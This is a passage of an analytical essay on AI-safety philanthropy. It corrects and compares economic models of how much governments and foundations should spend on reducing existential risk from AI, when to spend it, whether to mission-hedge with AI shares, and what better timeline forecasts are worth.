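The correction also makes the date of the danger more important than Jones's results suggest. With a 10% risk, the best amount to spend is about 28% of GDP a year if the danger is five years away, 16% if it is ten and 6% if it is twenty. The total varies much less, between 1.2 and 1.6 years' GDP. A forecast would therefore affect how fast to spend much more than the total, provided that the risk is large enough to justify spending.

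The rough case needs the same correction, because its figure of 180 is the value of a life divided by one year's consumption. If the spending lasts ten years, 1.8% becomes 0.18%. Spending 1% more would reduce a 1% risk by 0.01% of its size, or one chance in a million. That reduction is worth $3.4 billion if the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each. So 1% of the ten-year budget shouldn't exceed $3.4 billion, which limits the whole budget to $340 billion, or $34 billion a year.

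That is still about 19 times the roughly $1.8 billion that funders worldwide may give in 2026. The assumption behind it is also modest, since at an elasticity of 0.01, a 19-fold increase in spending would remove only about 3% of the risk.

The corrected rough case gives $34 billion a year and the corrected baseline gives nothing, although both assume a 1% risk and value a life at $10 million. They differ because the rough case assumes the first few billion dollars do much more good than later ones, while the baseline assumes the thousandth billion is nearly as useful as the first. The baseline's assumption seems wrong for a field in which funders can pick the best projects first, so the corrected zero isn't a good reason to spend nothing. But it means Jones's model can't support his remark to Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now" without a separate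 argument about what the money would achieve.

### An average of best budgets

The 8.1% average would be hard to use even if the units were corrected. In each simulation, Jones finds the best share for someone who already knows the risk and how well spending works, but a real government has to choose one share before it knows either.

If the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the overall chance of dying is 1%. Taken at face value, Jones's reported figures put the best share for a 1% risk at 15.8%. Averaging the best shares for 0% and 2%, which are zero and 23.2%, gives 11.6%, which is too low in this case.

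Averaging the best spending shares for each possible level of risk can also give a budget that is too high. Suppose there is a 90% chance of no risk and a 10% chance that the risk is 1%. The average of the best shares is about 1.6%, but the overall risk is 0.1%, and Jones notes that the best budget at that level is zero.

When projects work only above a certain size, the average of two possible budgets can be a worse choice than either one. If a problem needs either a $10 million project or a $50 million one, and nobody knows which, spending $30 million wastes $20 million in the first case and achieves nothing in the second. The right budget is the one with the best overall result across all the possible cases.

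Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* also raises the possibility that people dislike both the risk and not knowing its odds. They might then choose the budget that does best under the worst plausible set of probabilities, which needn't resemble an average.

### The break-even test

The trustees can skip estimating the total risk and ask how much a given sum has to achieve to be worth spending. At $10 million a life, $1 billion has to save 100 expected lives, or about 3 in 10 million of the US population. So $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance that all Americans die by about 3 in 10 million.

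This test requires an estimate of how much risk the money would remove, but not of whether the total risk is 0.4% or 10%. The amount removed may still depend on the total, because a programme can't remove more risk than there is. Even so, the test makes it possible to compare very different arguments on the same scale.

| Assumption | Fall in an American's chance of dying, per $1 billion |
| --- | --- |
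| Break-even at $10 million a life | 3 in 10 million |
| Jones's baseline, first billion | 1.2 in 10 million |
| Shulman and Thornley's programme, on average | 14 in 10 million |
| 1% risk and elasticity of 0.01, starting from $1.8 billion a year | about 55 in 10 million |

Jones's baseline assumption fails, and the other two pass. None of these effects has been measured. The disagreement about national budgets is over a number between roughly 1 and 55 in 10 million. Narrowing that range would be far more useful than estimating the chance of extinction more precisely.

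Shulman and Thornley get their figure by dividing the effect of their ten-year programme by its cost. The programme's parts cost about $320 billion in total, which they round up to $400 billion. For the effect, they use their lower estimate, which is that the programme reduces the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. An average American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the programme would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.

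At the low value of $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost up front and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting by 7% a year reduces the value to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, measured in years of life, goes to Americans who are alive now, so the programme's benefits exceed its cost even if future generations are ignored.

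These are cautious choices. With a larger risk reduction, a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits come to over 20 times the cost. But some health economists value a year of healthy life instead of a whole life. At $100,000 a year, the programme is worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs.

The calculation is less informative about AI than it looks, because AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the programme, about 3% of the itemized cost. Most of the rest goes on pandemics, where the case is much easier to make because it doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A pandemic that bad happens about once a century, so lowering its yearly probability from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year.

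The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is for the whole programme, and Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much of it comes from the AI work. On their cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would justify its cost if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1.5% of the reduction they expect from the whole programme. That seems a low bar for the part that addresses what Ord considers the largest of the three risks. But a reader who doubts that research can make AI safer could accept the rest of the programme without the AI spending.

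### What people would pay for certainty

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much larger figures than anyone else. They ask how much consumption a planner acting for all of humanity would give up to avoid extinction by an AI that has taken control. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. To remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and another 1% risk fifty years later, the planner would still give up at least 10%.

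These amounts are the most the planner would pay for a guarantee that removes the risk completely. They are not recommended budgets, because the calculation doesn't account for how effectively spending reduces the risk. If no amount of money could buy that guarantee, the planner might still be right to spend nothing.

The payments also start after an AI takeover, in an economy that grows by 30% a year. Someone who gives up 87.5% of their consumption then would return to their original standard of living within seven years. People in today's economy would find giving up the same share unbearable.

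The results depend heavily on how much people value extra consumption once they are already rich. Growiec and Prettner measure this mainly by risk aversion, which they set at 1 for the payments above. At that level, the planner would accept about a 45% risk of immediate extinction in exchange for 30% growth. At 1.5, which they consider more realistic, the planner would accept only a 0.28% risk. The payments would be even higher at this higher risk aversion, because the planner cares more about staying alive relative to getting richer.

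Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity underinvests colossally in AI safety. Their calculation shows that avoiding extinction is worth an enormous amount, which few people would dispute. But whether the world underinvests depends on how much additional spending would reduce the risk, as it does in Jones's analysis.

### Who would pay, and for what

Chevalier used asteroids as an example to check whether governments spend on extinction risks as these methods recommend. From 2015, the United States funded a programme that pushed a harmless asteroid off its path in 2022. She guesses that such efforts halved the danger from large impacts, which would lower the chance of Americans being wiped out over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That would save about 4,000 expected lives for $3 billion, a generous estimate of the cost. This works out to about $0.75 million a life, compared with Jones's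 benchmark of $7.5 million for the same ten-year horizon.

Perhaps people think extinction is less bad than the sum of everyone's deaths. Chevalier also suggests that the public may be poor at judging very small probabilities, in which case the low spending is a mistake and shouldn't guide the budget. The second explanation fits the polls better. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defense at all.

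She also worries that countries will free-ride on each other. Other countries would benefit from alignment research that the United States pays for, and they may speed up their own AI development if it slows down. This problem doesn't arise in Jones's model, because everyone in it spends the same share.

It is also unclear what hundreds of billions of dollars would buy. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI down dramatically (Gans, in *i think we will be ok*). That may be too strong, since money for containment and monitoring would have helped at OpenAI in July, but his doubt is reasonable for a budget this large. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so their main cost may be lost growth, which would not appear in a safety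 budget.

### The foundation's three proposals

To be worth funding, AI safety work has to save more lives per dollar for a private foundation than for a government. A government would otherwise spend the money on other public safety measures, at around $10 million per life saved, while a foundation could buy malaria nets. Suppose, for illustration, that nets save a life for every $5,000, so that $20 million saves 4,000 people. To match that, $20 million spent on AI safety has to save 4,000 expected lives among the world's 8 billion people, which means lowering the chance of extinction by 5 in 10 million.

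The trustees' earlier guesses about the $20 million proposal implied a reduction of between 6 in a billion and 35 in a million. The lowest figure only just passes the government's test, which for $20 million is also about 6 in a billion, and it falls far short of the nets. The highest is 70 times what the proposal needs to match the nets. The government's test is therefore nearly useless to these trustees, because almost any figure in their range passes it. Only part of the range beats the nets, so to use that comparison they have to decide which part they believe.

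To choose between $2 million, $20 million and $100 million, they should apply the test to each addition separately. The effects in this table are made up.

| Addition to the budget | Reduction needed to match the nets | Reduction expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First $2 million | 0.5 in 10 million | 3 in 10 million |
| Next $18 million | 4.5 in 10 million | 9 in 10 million |
| Next $80 million | 20 in 10 million | 16 in 10 million |

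The $100 million proposal passes as a whole, since it needs a reduction of 25 in 10 million and achieves 28. But the last $80 million would do more good if spent on malaria nets, so the trustees should spend only $20 million on the proposal. A new capability forecast should change that choice only if it changes their estimates of what the last $80 million would do. It might do so by showing that a project they had ruled out as premature could now be finished just in time.

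## When to spend it

Money the trustees don't spend this year can earn a return. At 5% a year after inflation, $20 million grows to about $33 million in ten years, which would pay for much more safety research. But researchers have to finish that work before dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives in year four, the account will hold about $24 million that can do little for safety.

Suppose the trustees see a 50% chance of transformative AI within nine years and assume the risk is the same each year until it arrives, which makes it 7.4% a year. At a 5% return, a dollar saved until next year grows to $1.05 but has a 7.4% chance of coming too late, so it is worth 1.05 × 0.926, or about 97 cents. The trustees should spend it now. At an 8.5% return, it would be worth slightly more than $1, and they should wait.

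This rule ignores that the field can use only so much money well in a single year, that old research loses its relevance, and that the first million dollars may do much more or much less good than the hundredth. A fuller answer needs a model of what the money buys.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

The single funder in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a 2022 model by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, starts with about $4 billion for AI risk. Each year the funder spends *x* on research and *y* on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. With their default values, three equations describe how capital *M*, research *R* and influence *I* change over time:

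d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x* − *y*

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns. Doubling research spending in a given year produces only 23% more new research, so spending $10 million a year for ten years buys five times as much research as spending $100 million in one year. The funder therefore can't save all the money and buy the same research at the last minute.

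The last term in the second and third equations is the rate at which past work loses its value. Research loses half its value in about 23 years, but influence does so in only 2.8, because the developers that listen to the funder may fall behind others. Influence also gets more expensive as more groups compete for it, so the factor *c* falls over time. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that the figure could eventually fall to 2%.

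Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, *S*. They can partly replace each other, but a funder with plenty of one and almost none of the other is poorly prepared. If AGI arrives in year *t*, the chance that it goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

*Q* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

Here *S*₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and *l* sets how steep the curve is around that point. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so the model weights the chance of success in each year by the probability *p* that AGI arrives then:

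∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × *e*^(−0.02*t*) d*t*

The factor *e*^(−0.02*t*) applies a 2% yearly discount for the chance that another catastrophe makes the work useless. The best spending schedule maximizes the integral. No formula gives that schedule, so a computer searches for it and sometimes misses it. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each of his estimates for at least five minutes, and sometimes only five.

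### Between 5% and 35% a year

The table shows the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Each column heading is the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The percentages in the first column are the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
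| Hard (4%) | 35% | 8% or 6% | 5%, 6.5% or 9% |

Two of the hard cases have several values because Cook and Corlouer contradict themselves. They give 8% for 2040 and 5% for 2050 in one passage, 6.5% for 2050 in another, and 6% for 2040 and 9% for 2050 in a third. The figures in the third passage are probably swapped, since 9% for 2040 and 6% for 2050 would roughly match the others.

The table of gains supports this reading. It compares the best schedule with spending 4% of capital every year. In the hard cases, the best schedule improves the result by 5.85% for 2040 and 1.55% for 2050, which suggests that the best rate is closer to 4% for 2050 than for 2040.

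The same table also contradicts the text's claim that the best schedule does about 30% better in the medium case for 2040, since it lists a gain of 14.9%. Timing matters most under short timelines, where the gain is 39.3% in the medium case and 37.6% in the easy one.

A fund can keep its value despite a high spending rate if its capital grows fast enough. Cook and Corlouer assume that capital grows by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%. If the slowdown is smooth, growth averages about 14% a year until 2030. A funder who spends 12% a year would have slightly more money at the end of the decade than at the start, while one who spends 35% would have less than a fifth of the original sum left.

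### Why difficulty works in both directions

If safety is hard rather than easy, the funder should spend faster when AGI is likely by 2030, but more slowly when AGI is likely by 2040 or 2050. The S-shaped curve is the reason for this difference.

In the easy case, the funder starts close to the steep middle of the curve and needs 5.5 more units of preparedness for an even chance of success. The funder needs 22 more units in the medium case and 64 in the hard case. These amounts follow from the starting chances of success and the steepness of the curve that Cook and Corlouer chose for each case.

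As a simplified example, suppose the funder can buy 20 units, divided between an early period and a late one, and whatever it buys early wears off by the late period. In the easy case, the first 10 units raise the chance of success from 25% to 71%, and the next 10 raise it to 95%. The second 10 add less than the first, so the funder should buy some for each period. In the hard case, the first 10 units raise the chance from 4% to 6.4%, and the next 10 raise it to 10.2%. The second 10 add more than the first, so the funder should buy all 20 units for the more likely period.

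| Difficulty | 60% chance that AGI comes early | 40% chance that AGI comes early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 12 units early, 8 late | 8 early, 12 late |
| Hard | 20 early, none late | None early, 20 late |

Making safety harder raises early spending from 12 units to 20 in one column and lowers it from 8 to 0 in the other. Spending changes less sharply in the full model because research lasts longer and diminishing returns make a sudden burst of spending less effective.

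Under short timelines, saving can still be best if the task is hard enough. Cook and Corlouer found one such case, in which AGI was likely by 2030 but the initial chance of success was only 0.1%. Nothing the funder could do by 2030 would help much, but a few decades of work might, so the best plan was to save in case AGI came late. This case is an exception because it also required a low discount rate and research that could largely substitute for influence.

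The size of the fund matters for a similar reason. A rich funder can pay to reach the steep part of the curve quickly, while a poor one does better to save until it can afford to get there.

### A late warning

Some of the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive might disappear shortly before it does. Cook and Corlouer call this a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows the date and can spend quickly. They guess that the funder would then have about six months, because they think a less careful company might be that far behind a leader that was holding back its own AGI for safety reasons. They also guess that the funder could spend only 10% of its money in that time, because it might doubt the alarm or be unable to sell its investments fast enough.

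Even so, the warning raised the value of the best plan by 36%. A full year's warning, with 20% of the money spent, raised it by 56%. Both increases are relative to a model with no warning, which is the basis for the main schedules.

The economist Philip Trammell found a mistake in this part of the model. The model lowers the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05 during the warning to represent hurried, less productive work. But whether a lower exponent makes money less productive depends on the unit used to measure spending.

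The unit of money used in the calculation determines whether late spending appears more or less productive than normal spending. Suppose the funder spends at a rate of $400 million a year on research. If we measure spending in millions of dollars, normal spending produces 400^0.3 ≈ 6.0 units of research a year and late spending produces 400^0.05 ≈ 1.3, so late spending is 78% less productive. If we measure the same spending in billions, normal spending produces 0.4^0.3 ≈ 0.76 and late spending produces 0.4^0.05 ≈ 0.96, so late spending is 26% more productive.

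Cook replied that the main schedules don't use the warning period, and that measuring in millions at least makes the exponent work in the intended direction. Both points are fair, but the unit still determines how much less productive the late money is, so the 36% and 56% figures are unreliable. The general idea doesn't depend on them, since a funder with cash and a list of grants ready to approve could use a warning better than one that had to start from nothing.

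It is also unclear whether the chance of a warning should make the funder spend faster or slower beforehand. In the main analysis, the chance of a warning raised the best spending rate, which surprised Cook and Corlouer. But in a later addition, Cook expected that removing the warning would raise the rate.

### Dickens's lower rates

Michael Dickens, who has written several analyses of when philanthropists should give, built a simpler model and got much lower rates. In his model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If the research falls short, everyone dies. If there is enough, the funder can spend the remaining money on other good things, whose value rises with the logarithm of the amount left.

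If AGI is likely around 2050, the best spending rate in this model peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median date for AGI is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. Even with a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, the best rate is only 5% a year for the first decade, then 1% to 2% if AGI still hasn't arrived.

Much of the gap comes from how the models value money left over when AGI arrives. In Cook and Corlouer's model, that money is wasted, though a warning may let the funder spend it in time, while in Dickens's model it still does good. In an earlier draft of Dickens's model, leftover money had no value, and the best spending rates were much higher, reaching 100% of the fund in a single decade under some conditions. The main change between the drafts was what the money was for, so that assumption alone can make a very large difference.

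Three other assumptions in Dickens's model also favor waiting. Dickens assumes the funder can turn any sum into research instantly, so waiting does less harm than it would if each year's spending had diminishing returns. His model leaves out the option of buying influence before its price rises. His funder's capital grows only through investment returns, while Cook and Corlouer also include the rapid growth that came from new donors. When Cook and Corlouer lowered their growth rate, their best spending rate fell too.

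Neither treatment of leftover money quite fits the trustees. They care about malaria nets as well as AI, so money they don't spend on safety still has value to them. But if AI goes well and makes the world much richer, their remaining millions may do less good than the same sum would today, because fewer people will need help. They could avoid the problem by first using the comparison with nets to decide how much to set aside for AI safety, and then scheduling only that money.

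The gap between the models also shrinks when the inputs are less certain. A month after the original publication, Cook drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges and looked for the one spending schedule that did best across all the draws. This handles uncertainty correctly, unlike Jones's average of best budgets. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook calls these results preliminary because he used few draws.

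How fast to spend also depends on what counts as spending. Cook and Corlouer built a second model that separates things that grow, such as skills, trust and the number of people in the field, from direct work whose effects soon wear off. In this model, a grant to train researchers is closer to saving, even though it appears as spending in the foundation's accounts. The funder should use no more than about 3% of its capacity a year on direct work under the 2040 and 2050 timelines, and 5% to 10% under the 2030 timeline.

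### One funder among many

Trammell accepts the general approach for a funder who controls the whole safety budget and whose choices don't change what AI developers do. He thinks a funder with only part of the money is in a game, where the best choice depends on what the other funders do and how they respond.

Suppose the field should spend $1.5 billion this year, and the other funders plan to spend $1.8 billion. A foundation that wants to bring the field closer to its best spending schedule should then save, even if its trustees expect AGI soon. If the others plan to spend only $1 billion, the foundation should spend faster than the field's best rate. If the others adjust their plans in response, the foundation may change the total very little.

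Cook thinks assuming a single funder works well enough, because the people who pay for this work share a goal. That is a reasonable defense of the model as advice to the whole field, but it doesn't help the trustees much, since they control at most about 1% of the yearly total and can't decide when other funders spend. They need to know whether money will be scarce later. Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donors, which favors spending now. If those donors don't appear and the present ones run down their funds by 2030, the trustees' savings could be very valuable in the 2030s.

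The model also leaves out safety research that universities and AI companies would do anyway. Cook and Corlouer consider this omission its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. The funder's schedule matters little if others will do most of the work.

Trammell thought the mistakes were large enough to make the numerical results unreliable, and advised anyone who wants a spending schedule to start from this model and check every detail. The best spending rate rises when each piece of research makes the next one cheaper, but also when it makes the next one more expensive, and this result still needs explaining.

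### Inputs from 2022

Even with the mistakes fixed, the published schedules would be out of date. In October 2022, the Metaculus forecast for AGI had a median of 2040, with a 25% chance by 2030. By July 2026, the site's median for the first general AI system was October 2032. The expected wait fell by about 12 years, from 18 to about six, and only four of those 12 years are due to the passing of time. This change favors faster spending.

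Cook and Corlouer's estimate of the available money was out of date a few weeks after they published it. They counted $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement, then the main source of money for AI safety, and assumed that about 15% would go to AI risk. But $17 billion of the total belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX then collapsed. Without his share, the same method gives about $2.3 billion for AI risk, roughly half the original estimate. In their runs with different starting sums, halving the money cut the value of the best plan from 0.317 to 0.219.

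His fortune also inflated the growth rate. Cook and Corlouer calculated their 20% a year from the rise in total wealth since 2015, when it was about $10 billion. Without him, the rate is only 6% or 7%. Slower growth favors slower spending, so this correction has the opposite effect to the one for timelines. Growth since then has depended on different donors, many of whom made their money from AI.

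The model's starting stock of research is also too low for today. It reflects total spending of about $365 million up to 2022, and this year's expected giving is $1.8 billion, about five times as much. The model leaves out AI systems that help with safety research. This omission was minor in 2022 but is serious now that OpenAI's agents complete a good share of the company's shorter research tasks.

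In the old table, the 35% for a 2030 median applied to a median eight years away, because the table dates from 2022. The closest match today is a median of 2034, so it would be a mistake to use that 35% for a median of 2030 now. Suppose the trustees put their median at 2035 and have set aside $200 million, the ten-year total from their earlier plan. At 25% to 35%, they would spend $50 million to $70 million in the first year. The 8% from Cook's random draws comes to $16 million, and Dickens's 5% to $10 million.

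Of the three proposals, only the $20 million one falls between $10 million and $70 million. That is a useful result from such unreliable models, but it depends on the $200 million figure, which can't be derived from any timing model.

### Whether money does most under short timelines

Forethought concludes that funders who want to prevent an AI takeover should focus on the possibility that AI fully automates its own research and development closer to 2035. It compares three dates by which this might happen: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. People often argue that funders should instead concentrate on the possibility that AI comes very soon, because fewer people are prepared for it and the danger of a takeover would be greater.

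Part of the reasoning is that before the end of 2027, the field is more likely to run short of experienced people than of money. By 2035, funders could have started new organizations and trained new researchers. AI progress might also be slower on the later timeline, giving funders longer to pay for large numbers of AI workers that people can still control. Forethought thinks people who already have the skills to do safety work should probably concentrate on the earlier date instead.

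The other part is what happens if people do prevent a takeover. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated the chances of avoiding other disasters, such as a small group seizing power or a major war, and multiplied them together. One found that the future would be worth about 30% more if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, and the other found about 50% more. A grant that cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as one that cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

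These figures are weak, because both researchers say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 ahead. One set of estimates also contains an error. Its factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the stated 0.14. Correcting this reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75% but doesn't change the order.

The point about what money can buy is more convincing, but it applies mainly to large funders. Forethought doubts that the field could make good use of tens of billions of dollars by 2027. A foundation choosing between $2 million and $100 million doesn't have that problem, and might find a good security project that needs money this month.

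With 2027 weeks away, a grant made now would have about a year to work in the earliest case. The trustees can prepare for that case by funding a few projects that are ready to start, and schedule the rest of the spending around dates between 2030 and 2040. A higher value in 2035 does not justify waiting until then, because organizations that need to be large by 2035 have to start growing years earlier.

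### Holding shares in AI companies

The trustees could instead invest part of the endowment in companies whose shares rise with AI progress, then sell the shares to pay for safety work. This strategy, which philanthropists call mission hedging, aims to give them more money if AI advances quickly. *A preliminary model of mission correlated investing* illustrates it with a donor who worries about climate change. An ordinary investor would put 10% of the portfolio in the oil company Exxon, but this donor puts in 19% to have more to give if oil use grows.

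Whether investing in AI companies is a good way to fund AI safety depends on when money does the most good. In a made-up example, trustees have $10 million to invest. A broad stock fund would turn it into $13 million whether AI progress is fast or slow. Shares in AI companies would be worth $25 million if progress is fast and $5 million if progress is slow. With a 40% chance of fast progress, both investments are worth $13 million on average, so the trustees can choose AI companies without expecting them to beat the market.

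On average, the AI shares do 26% more good than the stock fund if a dollar does twice as much good when progress is fast, and 23% less if it does twice as much when progress is slow. A trustee who agrees with Forethought that money is better aimed at later dates therefore has less reason to hedge.

*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* also examines how much AI progress varies and how closely any investment follows it, with discouraging results. A simple portfolio would have a correlation with AI progress of 0.3 at best, so AI progress would explain only about 9% of the variation in its returns. Under most of the assumptions the essay tests, a funder would do better with an ordinary diversified portfolio, using some borrowed money to increase the return.

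Concentrated investments also tend to grow more slowly. Suppose a broad fund typically compounds at 5% a year and its returns have a standard deviation of 15%. An AI portfolio with the same average yearly return but twice the standard deviation would typically compound at only 1.6%, because recovering from a large loss requires a larger percentage gain. After ten years, $100 million would typically become $163 million in the broad fund and $117 million in the AI portfolio.

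If share prices rise most just before AGI arrives, the trustees will get the money when there is little time left to use it. Owning the shares could also make them reluctant to pay for work that might slow the companies down, or lead the people they fund to suspect that they are reluctant.

The safety field as a whole may already be hedged too heavily against fast AI progress. Forethought expects that if AI advances quickly, the safety community will be fairly rich because of its investments in AI companies. Donors with those investments would have much less to give if progress stalled and share prices crashed. A foundation with its endowment invested outside AI could then keep paying researchers whose other funders had run out of money.

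## What a better forecast is worth

The trustees could spend part of their budget on learning more about when AI will arrive. That money would do no good if they made the same grants anyway. The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when you learn something before making it. The trustees can calculate it for a simple case.

### Two plans and one forecast

Suppose the trustees have $20 million and two plans for spending it. The fast plan pays for monitoring tools and security fixes that work within a year or two. The slow plan trains new researchers and supports long theoretical projects. The table shows how much each plan reduces risk, in made-up units, if transformative AI arrives within five years and if it doesn't.

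| Plan | AI comes soon | AI comes late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 10 | 7 |
| Slow | 6 | 9 |

If *p* is the chance that AI comes soon, the fast plan yields 7 + 3*p* on average and the slow plan yields 9 − 3*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one third. The trustees should choose the fast plan if *p* is higher than that and the slow plan if it is lower.

With a 50% chance that AI comes soon, they choose the fast plan and expect 8.5 units. If they could learn when AI will come before choosing, they would get 10 units if it comes soon and 9 if it comes late, for an average of 9.5. Perfect knowledge of the date is therefore worth 1 unit, and any real forecast is worth less.

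Suppose a new forecast raises their estimate from 50% to 60%. They still choose the fast plan, so the forecast is worth nothing to this decision, even if it is perfectly accurate. If the forecast instead lowers their estimate to 20%, the fast plan would yield 7.6 units and the slow plan 8.4, so they switch to the slow plan and gain 0.8 units.

The trustees don't know in advance whether a study will raise or lower their estimate. The estimates it could leave them with must average out to their current 50%, because if they expected the study to raise their estimate, they should raise it now. A study that will leave them at either 40% or 60% is worthless, since they would choose the fast plan either way. A study that is equally likely to leave them at 20% or 80% is worth half of 0.8 units, or 0.4. At $20 million for 8.5 units, they could reasonably pay up to about $0.9 million for it.

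Other funders can also read a published forecast. If the whole field, which spends $1.8 billion a year, were in the same position, the same study would improve its results by nearly 5%, worth about $85 million. A single foundation gets so little of this benefit that it may refuse to pay for a forecast the field badly needs.

A forecast is worth most to someone whose probability estimate is near the point where the plans have equal expected value. For the trustees, that point is one third, where perfect knowledge would gain them 1.33 units. At 90% it would gain them only 0.2, because they already expect to choose the right plan, though they could be wrong.

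### Being certain of the wrong date

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimates how much that kind of mistake matters. He uses the single-funder model from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* and compares two forecasts of when AGI will arrive, one with a median of 2027 and the other with a median of 2039, which was the Metaculus forecast at the time. He finds the best spending schedule for each forecast, then scores both schedules under both forecasts. Each score is the model's discounted chance that AGI goes well, at the medium level of difficulty.

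| Schedule designed for | Score if the 2027 view is right | Score if the 2039 view is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 median | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| 2039 median | 0.178 | 0.172 |

Correcting a mistaken forecast of 2039 takes a funder from 0.178 to 0.213, a gain of 20%. If the mistaken forecast was 2027, correcting it takes the funder from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35%.

Cook's summary swaps these two figures, giving a 40% gain for moving from the later date to the earlier one and 20% for the reverse. His detailed figures show a greater loss from false certainty about an early date, and his analysis likewise finds the greatest gains for people who are mistakenly confident in short timelines. His second model, in which the funder builds up skills and people instead of capital, also shows a larger gain for moving from the earlier date to the later one (45%) than for the reverse (18%).

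The likely reason is that money spent early can't be spent later. A funder that expects AGI in 2027 will have little left for the 2030s, and much of the influence it bought will have worn off by then. A funder that expects AGI in 2039 will still have paid for some useful work by 2027.

These gains are for a funder who starts out almost certain and wrong, and an undecided funder has less to gain. If the funder gives each view a 50% chance, the 2039 schedule scores 0.175 on average and the 2027 schedule 0.170. Knowing which view is right would raise the average to about 0.193, which is 10% better than the 2039 schedule. That 10% is an upper limit, because the undecided funder could probably find a compromise schedule that beats both.

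A forecast that only slightly changes a funder's mind is worth almost nothing. Cook finds little or no gain when a funder's confidence in one of the views shifts by less than 10 percentage points, and very little from a move between 40% and 60%. The trustees' forecast in the earlier example was worthless because they had only two plans to choose from. Cook's funder can adjust the schedule slightly, but slight adjustments near the best schedule make hardly any difference.

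A 10-point change in the weight on the early view moves the median by roughly a year. For a funder who is evenly split, the combined median is 2030. Raising the weight on the early view to 75% brings the median forward to 2028, and lowering it to 25% pushes it back to 2033. The trustees' median would also move by about a year if METR reported a doubling time of 89 days instead of 131. On Cook's figures, one such report would hardly justify a meeting about the spending schedule, although several in the same direction would add up.

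Cook was less confident in these results than in the original schedules, and expected the gains to be smaller if the model allowed for more uncertainty about its other inputs. He also noticed that the field was spending no more than 3% of its capital a year in 2022, which was slower than even the 2039 schedule. Funders could therefore see that they should spend faster without knowing which view was right. That may no longer be true, because giving is now about five times the total spent up to 2022, and the date may matter more to the schedule than it did then.

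### The dispute over funding forecasts

Marcus Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, and he thinks donors should stop paying for forecasting. His 2026 essay, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, estimates that the effective altruism movement has put nearly $100 million into forecasting. He cites a malaria charity that has saved about 200,000 lives, but knows of hardly any case where a forecast led to "demonstrably better decisions" about something donors care about. He suspects that forecasting keeps getting money because people in the movement enjoy it.

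His total is uncertain, because the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, replied that it had never received the millions he mentioned, and he accepted the correction. Another commenter guessed that forecasting gets about $10 million a year of the money for AI and other long-term causes, and only if the count includes projects like *AI 2027* and METR. That is about 0.6% of the field's $1.8 billion, so forecasting would pay for itself if it made the rest of the money do 0.6% more good. This would be a small improvement, but Abramovitch complains that nobody has shown that forecasting leads to any improvement.

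Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote the longest reply. He declares an interest, because the institute depends on the kind of grant that Abramovitch wants to end. He says the institute's work has informed AI companies' policies on safeguards for more capable models, and that it has advised senior US national security officials. He also says most of the details are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the companies would have done the same anyway, as one critic suspects.

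Rosenberg also concedes that he has been underwhelmed by how well experts and superforecasters predict AI progress, which they often underestimate. He says the impact of forecasting research has been "far from the dream I've long had for it", and he is unsure whether it will have enough impact in future.

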